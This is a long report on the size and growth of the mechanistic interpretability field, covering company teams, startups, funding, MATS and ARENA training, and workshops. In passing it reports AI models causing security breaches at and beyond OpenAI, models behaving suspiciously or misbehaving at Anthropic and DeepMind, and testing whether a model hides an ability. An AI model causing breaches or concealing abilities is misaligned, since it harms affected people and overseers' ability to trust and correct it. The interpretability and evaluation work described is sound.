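Anthropic has since been less precise about the team's size. Its job advertisement *Research Manager, Interpretability* describes the team as fast-growing and says it is hiring engineers and scientists, but gives no headcount. Neither does the team page, which lists 35 articles. McAleese's outside estimate of 40 is therefore the best figure for 2025. If it is right and covers interpretability alone, the team doubled in about 13 months after June 2024. An error of up to ten people in the estimate would put the doubling time between 10 and 20 months.

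Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so an interpretability team of 40 would have been under 2% of the company. The company had more than doubled in size within months, and even a fast-growing team can become a smaller part of a company growing at that rate. Within interpretability, however, Anthropic has about a third of the FTEs in McAleese's list. In the *New Yorker* article *What Is Claude?*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus calls Anthropic the discipline's "nerve center", which seems fair in a comparison of companies but less so in a count of everyone who publishes papers.

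### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Nanda worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. DeepMind doesn't publish the team's size. Eight people, including Nanda and Lewis Smith, signed its December 2025 strategy post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but that number is only a rough guide because some members may not have signed and some signatories may have been visitors. When the team set up an applied interpretability group under Arthur Conmy, it planned for only Conmy and one new hire.

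Nanda's team is part of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven research areas there, including Nanda's. In 2024 the wider safety group had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the first part of 2024. These figures cover the whole group, and interpretability may have grown faster or slower than the other areas. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) announced that the group was recruiting in all its areas. Nanda mentioned on the podcast that Been Kim runs another interpretability team at the company, whose work is very different in style from most mechanistic research. Kim helped lead a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

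Counting employees also misses much of the research that such a team makes possible. Shah and Farquhar report that the safety team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Nanda alone has trained about 50 people through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. A count of employees would list them under their later employers, or leave them out if they have none.

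OpenAI employed the whole founding group in 2020, but its interpretability staff is now the hardest to count among the three companies. McAleese's list gives it 15 FTEs for all technical safety and no separate figure for interpretability, and Amodei wrote in 2025 only that it had "some interpretability efforts". Its leaders became much more interested in interpretability in 2026. After OpenAI's models caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata was one of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* at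 OpenAI, and he is now at Goodfire.

Announcements of new teams can overstate the field's growth, because researchers move between employers. Chris Olah's move from OpenAI to Anthropic created a new team without adding a researcher to the field. Former members of DeepMind's safety team now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Counting researchers at every organisation at about the same time avoids counting such people twice.

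### Teams that keep their name but change their work

Between 2024 and 2026 the two best-known company teams moved away from the kind of research that gave the field its name. DeepMind's team got mostly negative results when it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and it shifted most of its effort elsewhere. Its members now build probes that detect misuse of Google's Gemini models, and investigate cases where a model has behaved suspiciously. Anthropic's team had aimed for most of its history at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but by December 2026 it was concentrating on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason was that Anthropic increasingly needed people to find out why its models had misbehaved.

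Researchers who move from full reverse engineering to training probes that spot dangerous requests still count as part of the field under the broad technical definition, but may not under the narrow one, even if they stay on the same team. A count based on team names would miss this change, and would show growth even if the number of people working on full reverse engineering had fallen. No published headcount separates the two kinds of work, so there is no way to tell whether that number has fallen.

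Coding agents are also changing how much work a full-time equivalent represents. Farquhar and Shah tell applicants that they care mostly about how productive people are with coding agents, and that they expect most candidates who refuse to use them to fail the engineering interviews. A researcher in 2026 can run experiments that would have occupied several people in 2020, so headcounts increasingly understate the growth in what a team can do. For related reasons, paper counts tend to overstate growth in the number of researchers.

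### Startups and nonprofits

Six of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's list were founded in 2024, and they account for 57 of the 122 FTEs. This is probably the list's clearest evidence of growth, since those positions didn't exist in earlier years. Some of the founders and employees had already worked on interpretability at companies or universities, so not all of the 57 were new to the field.

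Goodfire is by far the largest of the six, with 29 people. It is a commercial company that aims to sell tools for understanding and redesigning models, so some of its staff presumably work on products or with customers. Transluce, with 15, is a nonprofit that builds open tools for examining AI systems. Decode Research has only two people in the list, but more research depends on it than its size suggests, because it runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features that sparse autoencoders have found.

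Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, has 8 FTEs and studies how structure forms inside a network during training. A strict definition of the field might exclude it, because its methods come largely from a branch of statistics rather than the study of circuits. Tilde, Guide Labs and Simplex have 11 FTEs between them. These organisations are so small that one resignation or one generous guess can change the figure for a group by a fifth or even a half. The errors partly cancel in the total, but the figures for individual groups are unreliable.

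### University groups and the UK AI Security Institute

David Bau's group at Northeastern University has 12 FTEs in the list, more than most of the startups, and Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has 5. University groups are hard to measure in FTEs because doctoral students take courses and teach, professors have several projects, and many students spend a year on interpretability before turning to something else. Tegmark's group has also worked on other subjects, so the 5 is presumably an estimate of its interpretability work only.

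A founding date can also mislead. Wattenberg and Viégas were both well known for making machine-learning systems easier to see and understand before "mechanistic interpretability" was a common term. If a future list added their Harvard group with a recent founding year, they would appear to be new to the field, when they should be counted at both dates.

Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics and independent researchers, because it resembles basic science and many parts of it need little computing power. That helps explain how the number of papers from outside the companies grew so quickly. The argument applies less well to the largest models, whose weights are usually secret. Farquhar and Shah list access to such models, and to the details of how Google built them, among the reasons to join DeepMind.

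McAleese lists 50 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and counts them all under evaluations. Any who work on interpretability are therefore missing from the interpretability count of 122. Work at the institute can span both fields, since someone testing whether a model is hiding an ability may use both probes and ordinary questions.

### Who pays

Companies fund their interpretability teams from general research budgets and don't report the cost separately, but salaries give a rough idea of it. Anthropic's advertisement for an interpretability manager offers a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000, at which 40 people would cost $14 million to $17 million a year. Many researchers will earn a different salary from a manager's, and the estimate leaves out shares, benefits and computing power, so the true cost is probably a good deal higher. It is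 still tiny beside Anthropic's revenue, which by April 2026 was running at over $30 billion a year, according to Observer, or about 2,000 times the estimated salary bill.

Venture capital has become the most visible source of funding. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 and announced a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of its venture funding comes from an AI company, Anthropic, which Amodei had said was investing in interpretability startups.

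A company usually spends the money from a funding round over several years. If each of Goodfire's 29 people in 2025 cost $500,000 a year in total, the two rounds together would pay for all of them for nearly 14 years. Investors don't usually fund a company just to keep its current staff, so Goodfire must be planning to hire many more people, buy a lot of computing power, or both. It has also said that it wants to use interpretability to design models, and that work may be closer to capability research than to safety research.

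OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. The price shows how much a leading AI company thought the expertise might be worth. Most of the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders rather than to research, and the purchase would have moved existing researchers from one employer to another.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions "tens of millions of dollars" that went into the field after the first successes with sparse autoencoders in 2023. That figure seems plausible, if a little low, for the period up to 2025, since Goodfire's first large round would account for most of it. It was out of date by early 2026, when Goodfire alone had raised $200 million.

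Nonprofits and universities depend on smaller sums, which are harder to attribute to interpretability specifically. Open Philanthropy, long one of the main funders of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical safety projects in one 2025 call, and interpretability was one of many eligible subjects. Public money has mostly reached the field through ordinary science funding and the UK institute's staff budget. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a project, led by Bau's university, that lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter the activations of large open models over the internet. The award is 6% of the size of Goodfire's 2026 round, but it pays for equipment that many groups can share, including groups that would not appear on any list of AI safety organisations.

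## Training programmes and self-study routes into the field

Someone who can already program can go from a first tutorial to a first paper on mechanistic interpretability in about a year. The first few months cost very little because the exercises, the software and many suitable models are free. Finding a supervisor is much harder. MATS, the largest mentoring programme in AI safety, had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

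### The first few months

Nanda advises beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics before they start doing research. They need to be comfortable with linear algebra, since a feature is a direction and most methods add, subtract or compare vectors. They should also write a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, from scratch. They should then practise four techniques on a model such as GPT-2 Small: activation patching, training probes, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and looking up the inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. Nanda thinks academics often make the mistake of reading papers for months before they write any code.

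One of his exercises shows how little equipment this takes. The beginner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through the small model and records the activations **h** in a middle layer. The difference between the two averages,

**v** = mean(**h** for happy prompts) − mean(**h** for sad prompts),

is a direction that may represent happiness. The beginner then adds **v** to the model's activations while it writes new text, and a second language model rates how happy the results are. If the ratings rise, the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

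For experiments like this, Nanda recommends two free software libraries. TransformerLens lets users read and alter a language model's activations and works best on models with up to about 9 billion weights, though a version still in testing in September 2025 also handled much larger ones. nnsight gives users remote access to some models, including one with 405 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. Small models run free on Google Colab, an online service that lends out processors, but Nanda finds it too limiting for long-term use and advises people to learn to rent a processor.

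Once beginners have learned the basics, Nanda recommends throwaway projects of one to five days each. Beginners seldom pick good problems, so he suggests extending a published paper or taking a problem from one of the lists he posts online. After two to four weeks, they move on to projects of a week or two, and drop each one unless it is going very well. They publish write-ups of the best of these, which he considers a newcomer's best credential. He also tells beginners to use chatbots as tutors throughout, an option that people starting in 2020 did not have, and supplies a large file of papers, tutorials and source code to load into them.

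### ARENA's five-week course

Many of the exercises Nanda recommends come from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which Callum McDougall founded. Anyone can work through them alone, and ARENA also teaches them in London. The programme's second run, in mid-2023, already covered mechanistic interpretability.

ARENA's eighth run, in May and June 2026, spent one of its five weeks on mechanistic interpretability. Participants built and trained a transformer, found induction heads, and worked through probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders. ARENA asked the 26 people who finished to rate themselves out of ten before and after the course. Their average rating for mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4, and for confidence in identifying circuits from 4.3 to 7.9. Nobody tested the participants, so these ratings measure confidence better than skill.

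ARENA participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the whole course alone, so by that estimate the programme saved them about a month. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. For people who would not otherwise have done the work, the benefit is larger than a month saved.

Demand for places has grown much faster than supply. ARENA had 28 participants in its fifth run, and 26 people finished its eighth. Applications rose 54% within half a year, from about 370 for the seventh run to 571 for the eighth.

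### How MATS works

MATS gives people a new problem and a senior researcher to discuss it with, whereas a course like ARENA teaches known results. Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 first described their background and chose broad areas such as empirical research or theory. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. MATS then had language models score the applications, and 804 people applied to particular mentors. The mentors interviewed or tested many of them and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

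MATS fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS expects them to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants get one.

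Many fellows need the extra time, because a paper usually takes longer than three months. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that by May 2026, 62% of fellows from the summer 2024 cohort had a publication, compared with 14% of those from winter 2026. MATS attributes most of the gap to the later fellows having had less time to publish. Paper counts therefore lag well behind the number of people in training.

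Unlike most courses, MATS pays its students. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing power for technical projects (MATS, 2026). Three years earlier, the stipend was $4,800 a month.

The next table shows how the programme has grown. The fellows work on all areas of AI safety, including policy.

| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
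|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | by nomination | about 5 | – | – |
| Summer 2022 | – | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | – | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | – | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,300 (estimate) | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

MATS grew from 31 fellows in its first full programme, in summer 2022, to a cohort of 120 four years later. That is growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with a colleague, said in January 2026 that it had doubled every year of its history, in the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community". His claim holds if the count starts with the pilot, in which he was one of about five participants. He may also have been thinking of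 MATS's staff. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026, so its yearly intake should now grow faster than the size of each cohort.

Applications grew faster than places, then levelled off. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants, five times as many as in winter 2023–24. A year later, there were slightly fewer applicants.

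### Interpretability's share of MATS

MATS has reported interpretability's share of its research for only some cohorts, and each time it counted something different.

| Cohort | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations featuring interpretability of any kind | 52% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows whose mentor was in the interpretability track | 23% |

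The jump to 52% is partly due to a change of definition, because MATS counted only mechanistic projects in summer 2023. The later fall was at least partly deliberate, as the organisers said after the winter 2023–24 programme that they would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

MATS chose mentors for the following winter with the help of 12 outside advisers, who rated the candidates out of ten. It generally accepted anyone who averaged seven or more, and added some lower-rated people to make the research more varied. It accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied (29%), compared with half of the applicants from other areas. Five of the advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability themselves, so a lack of knowledge or interest among the advisers is unlikely to explain the lower rate.

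The absolute number of MATS fellows working on interpretability probably fell too. If the winter 2023–24 presentations were a fair sample of the 63 fellows, about 33 of them worked on it. A year later, 18 did. Interpretability preprints doubled between 2023 and 2024, so most of that growth must have come from something other than a larger MATS intake.

No comparable share exists for summer 2026 because the application form no longer has a separate category for interpretability. Interpretability now comes mostly under "empirical" research, which 107 of the 126 people with offers had selected.

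### Neel Nanda's stream

Each mentor's group at MATS is called a stream, and Nanda's has its own admissions process. In August 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He prefers this to judging people by credentials. Some unsuccessful applicants told him they had enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a career in research.

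Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They would study part-time and try small projects for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. The sprint would largely determine which eight or so went on to the 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week.

Meetings with four pairs take six hours a week, or 72 hours over the whole phase. That is 18 hours per paper if each pair finishes one. Nanda's total time is higher, since he also reads applications, answers messages and supervises people who stay on for an extension. Even so, one senior researcher can evidently supervise several papers at once if the junior researchers work well on their own.

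By August 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS, and 15 papers at top conferences. He says the typical participant publishes at least one paper at a top venue as joint first author. The totals are just about consistent with this, since 15 papers with two first authors each would cover 30 of the 50 people if nobody appeared twice. By summer 2026 he had worked with about 60 MATS scholars.

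Seven of the 50 were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies in 2025, including Arthur Conmy, and two led teams at the UK AI Security Institute. Selection must explain some of this success, since Conmy and Josh Engels, another participant, had each written several good papers before they joined. But five of the eight people in the summer 2025 research phase had started with very little experience of the field.

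People who leave after the exploration phase can also benefit. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other mentors at MATS. A count of people who completed the research phase would not include them.

His students' research topics have changed along with his own. He is now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse engineering, and a student in his stream can spend a whole project reading and editing a model's written reasoning without studying its activations. Such work doesn't meet even the broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, although most people would still count the student as a new member of the field.

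### Other routes

LASR Labs, a research programme with 12 to 16 participants per cohort, is much smaller than MATS. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where* describes the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave a job or family to study abroad. People often combine these programmes, and ARENA (2025) lists both MATS and LASR among the places its graduates went next, so adding up the programmes' alumni would count many people two or three times.

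Hackathons reach far more people but require much less work. Apart Research had run 45 by November 2025, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports. Some of the hackathons were about interpretability, including one where participants tried out Goodfire's tools. People can find out in a weekend whether they like the subject, but few of the participants could be counted as researchers based on that work alone.

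A doctorate is the slowest route and may well be the most common. Kidd recommends it to many people because fellows who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average. Some people do both a doctorate and a training programme. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had a PhD or were studying for one, and the same was true of 12 of the 26 people who finished ARENA in June 2026. Doctoral students who never join such a programme probably make up much of the field, since most recent safety papers come from people with no link to the known safety organisations and programmes.

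### Where MATS alumni go

MATS has trained a large share of the field's specialists. It says it had hosted 446 fellows across all areas of AI safety by January 2026. If a fifth to a half of them worked on interpretability, that would be roughly 90 to 220 people. The number still working on it will be smaller, because some have changed subject or left AI safety.

Information about what MATS fellows did after the programme comes mainly from surveys. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered one. Participation was voluntary, and people with good news are more likely to reply, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound. Across the 106 fellows whose answers are available by cohort, 64% had published something since the programme and 33% had a paper at a top conference.

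The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. 95% of the 106 respondents are listed at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. Some overlap is natural, because a company's safety team could count as either. But the written summary of the same data gives a range of 50% to more than 80% for work at safety organisations. The answers may cover more than current jobs, such as any connection with an employer.

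In 2024, MATS ran an earlier, smaller but clearer survey, which 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. About 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS now reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. None of these figures separates interpretability from other safety research.

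Alumni have also created employers, co-founding at least three of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's list: Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research. MATS counts Decode Research among the results of its summer 2024 cohort.

Kidd said in January 2026 that to be hired at an existing organisation, people need a piece of research with their name on it, strong technical skills and references from people the employer trusts. MATS can provide the research and the references in a few months. When the 2025 survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing employers what people can already do.

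### Would they have entered the field anyway?

A programme that accepts 6% of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Measuring what the training adds requires knowing what the same people would have done without it, and almost nobody has tried to find out. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR and the Anthropic Fellows programme, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

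Participants' answers suggest that many were already moving into the field. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter otherwise. Alignment research, mostly without a mentor, was the answer for 37%, while 21% said they would have worked on something else at a technology company. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth run had full-time safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six had accepted or received the offers before it began.

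Other answers suggest that MATS had a real effect. In the same 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS did not report the two answers separately, which makes the figure less informative because "possibly" is a weak claim. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that its research programme would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

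Kidd told Thomas-Walters in a reply that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. This is a reasonable aim in a field that doubles every year or so. If a programme brings everyone in a year early, the field can be about twice as large at any given date, even if it gains nobody in the long run. Few programmes can have had an effect that large, but bringing people in even a few months early would noticeably raise the headcount for 2025.

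The best estimate of how many people join the field only because of a training programme comes from AI Safety Camp, an older programme that puts volunteers into project teams. An outside assessment commissioned by the camp concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers because of it. The camp is shorter and less selective than MATS. The rate at MATS could be higher because its fellows get more help, or lower because more of them were already committed when they started.

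Thomas-Walters points out that a graduate who would not otherwise have entered the field adds nothing to its size by taking an existing job if an equally good candidate would have filled it. New organisations and independent researchers with their own grants avoid this problem.

Thomas-Walters proposes a fairly cheap study using the scores that programmes already give applicants. It would compare the later careers of applicants just above the cut-off with those of applicants just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so any difference would mostly be due to the programme. The method suits MATS better than most programmes because its applications are a poor guide to performance. In three recent cohorts, they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to MATS (2026). Most programmes are too small to use the method alone and would have to pool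 their data.

People who reapply would complicate the comparison. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. If many of those who narrowly miss a place get into the next cohort, or join LASR instead, the two groups will have had similar training, and the study will underestimate the programme's effect. Researchers could correct for this by recording who later joined another programme, but they would need several programmes to cooperate.

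## Dedicated workshops and the meeting of two research communities

Mechanistic interpretability had its first academic workshop in July 2024, and the third, in July 2026, received 801 submissions. But language-processing researchers had held a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks every year since 2018, and more than 600 people signed up for the 2018 workshop. Some of the field's apparent growth therefore comes from these researchers joining a community that had developed separately from their own.

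### How a workshop works

A workshop is usually a one-day meeting attached to a large conference, and researchers apply to hold one by sending the conference a proposal. For its 2026 workshops, ICML asked for two pages on the topic, timetable, speakers and organisers. It looked for new and promising topics and for programmes with plenty of time for posters and discussion, and it told applicants that the first or second workshop on a theme had a better chance than a long-running series. These criteria favour young fields, so getting a workshop is better evidence that a topic is new than that many people work on it.

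ICML workshops are organized quickly. ICML set a deadline of 13 February 2026 for workshop proposals and planned to announce its choices on 20 March. The call for papers, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), went out on 8 April, with submissions due on 8 May. Authors were to receive decisions by 12 June, about a month before the meeting in Seoul.

Workshop reviewers apply a lighter test than reviewers at a main conference. At the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, authors could submit four or eight pages, and reviewers judged the papers on originality, technical strength and relevance without knowing who wrote them. The workshop was also non-archival, meaning acceptance didn't count as formal publication, so authors could present early results, improve the paper and then send it to a conference. This suits someone three months into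 a first project, but adding together counts of workshop papers, preprints and conference papers can count the same research more than once.

The 2024 workshop had talks, a panel, an invitation-only evening social and two hour-long poster sessions, where authors explain their work to anyone who stops. For newcomers, the contacts may matter more than having a paper accepted. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* describes how a new employee of Timaeus, who had never attended an academic conference in person, went to the next workshop to present a poster and meet other AI safety researchers. NEMI (2025), a regional meeting in Boston, set aside several sessions for matching attendees into teams.

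### Attendance and submissions since 2018

The older workshop, BlackboxNLP, was first held in Brussels in October 2018 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports 75 submissions, while the preface to the proceedings (BlackboxNLP, 2018) gives 76.

| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
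|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2018 | 75 or 76 | – | more than 600 signed up |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML 2024 | 143 | 93 | – |
| New England, 2024 | – | 21 posters | – |
| New England, 2025 | – | 75 posters | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | – | more than 600 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML 2026 | 801 | – | – |
| New England, 2026 | more than 100 | – | nearly 300 |

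*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next workshop, gives the attendance figure for the NeurIPS 2025 workshop. About as many people had signed up for BlackboxNLP seven years earlier. Signing up isn't quite the same as attending, and NeurIPS is a huge conference, with some 29,000 people in 2025. Even so, research on the inner workings of language models clearly had a large audience before most of that audience had heard the term "mechanistic interpretability".

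Submissions grew much faster. They rose 5.6-fold between the May 2024 and May 2026 deadlines, doubling about every nine months. The doubling time fell from 13 months before August 2025 to between six and seven months afterwards. AI-generated papers probably account for some of that acceleration. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. They had room for only about 200 posters in Seoul, so they offered virtual posters to other papers that were good enough. Attendance and poster numbers depend partly on the size of the room, which is one reason to measure growth by submissions despite the AI-generated papers.

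BlackboxNLP's proceedings hardly grew during the boom. The workshop's page in the online archive lists 29 papers for 2019, 33 for 2020, a peak of 44 for 2021, and 33 again for 2025. The older community may still have been growing, because ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference in 2020 and authors no longer needed a workshop to find an audience.

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI, grew about as fast as the international one. The programme for its first meeting, NEMI (2024), lists 21 posters, nine of them by people at Harvard. The next year's list of accepted work, NEMI (2025), has 75. Only six of the 22 people who presented posters in 2024 appear again, so the other 69 posters came from people who had not presented the year before, though many may already have worked on the subject. The third meeting, in August 2026, had nearly 300 attendees,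 some from California, the UK and the Netherlands, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). The startup Goodfire was one of that meeting's two sponsors.

Other communities have started to hold their own meetings. NeurIPS (2025) also included a workshop for cognitive scientists and interpretability researchers. Organisers used the funding site Manifund to propose *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, the computer-vision conference. *Zoom In*, where the field started, was also about vision and studied an image classifier.

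### Two communities with the same subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split between the two groups as a historical accident. Around 2020, machine learning still largely meant computer vision. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR as cited any of the ACL conferences. The circuits approach was new in computer vision but much less so in language processing, where researchers had been relating the behaviour of language models to particular neurons, layers and directions since about 2016. They had also argued at length over whether a correlation between an activation and a grammatical category showed that the network used that information.

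When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they brought in people from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many came because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on company sites, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build more powerful AI.

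The two groups therefore had few occasions to meet. Many language-processing researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that its members took these researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability widened the gap by starting their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the subject from one of these could easily miss BlackboxNLP and the work presented there.

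### Complaints about rediscovered methods

The two communities met properly in 2023, when mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, and the meeting went badly at first. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT said it was the "time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were not new.

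Research on probes shows why this mattered for research quality as well as for credit. A flexible enough classifier can learn a task by itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the network it reads from. Language-processing researchers had found that some early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and by 2019 the better studies included controls. Critics later raised a similar objection to sparse autoencoders, that a direction may look meaningful without affecting the model's output. Newcomers who knew the earlier debate could have tested for this from the start.

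Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations, as in Nanda's exercise for beginners, also has a precedent. In 2013, natural language processing researchers were doing arithmetic on word vectors.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Induction heads are a good example. Earlier studies had described the easily predicted behaviour of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. The 2022 work explained how heads in different layers work together, and it impressed the older community as well. Both sides seem to have had a point, since many of the tools had precedents but the focus on how components interact led to new findings.

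Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and much of their evidence for the dispute comes from social media posts, which are a poor sample of what researchers thought. However, they discussed their account with people on both sides, including Olah, Nanda and Belinkov. On a panel about mechanistic interpretability at BlackboxNLP in 2023, Nanda accepted one of the complaints, that his community's new interest in peer review had not extended to specialised language-processing venues. ACL's preprint policy, which it has since changed, had been one deterrent.

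### Why academics adopted the name

Despite these complaints, many language-processing researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives. Professors need students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Academics also need grants, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available, had given millions for research under that name. At many elite universities, student societies discussed the subject over free meals. Researchers who already studied the insides of language models could benefit from this interest and funding by slightly changing how they described their work.

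Researchers also had intellectual reasons to adopt the name. The newer community's papers were attracting most of the attention, and using its vocabulary was a way to join the discussion. Barez and colleagues put more weight on these reasons, describing scattered groups that came together under one term as interest in the internals of networks grew. The two accounts are compatible, but if funding ended, people who adopted the name for grants would presumably drop it, while people who now share methods and colleagues would have less reason to.

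The lists of speakers and organisers suggest that the two communities now at least share colleagues. The organisers of the 2024 workshop wrote that industry and academia still worked in fairly separate circles, each with its own notation, and invited Saphra onto their panel. Belinkov spoke on a panel at the first New England meeting. Andreas, who had joked about reinventing probes, was on the senior committee of the second meeting, and Saphra was on the senior committee of the third, NEMI (2026). Wiegreffe helped to organise the NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

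Methods have moved in the other direction. BlackboxNLP (2025) ran a shared task, in which teams compete on the same problem, with a track for locating circuits. Its list of *Accepted Papers* includes circuit-tracer, a software library for finding circuits that was also shown at the New England meeting that year, and a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Other papers on the list treat language models as black boxes, without examining their activations, so the programme still extends beyond mechanistic interpretability.

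### Wider calls for papers

The workshops' definition of the field has broadened since 2024. In that year's call, the organizers described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms people can understand. They asked for cases where the field's methods beat alternatives such as linear probes in a fair comparison, which made probing a rival method, at least for that purpose.

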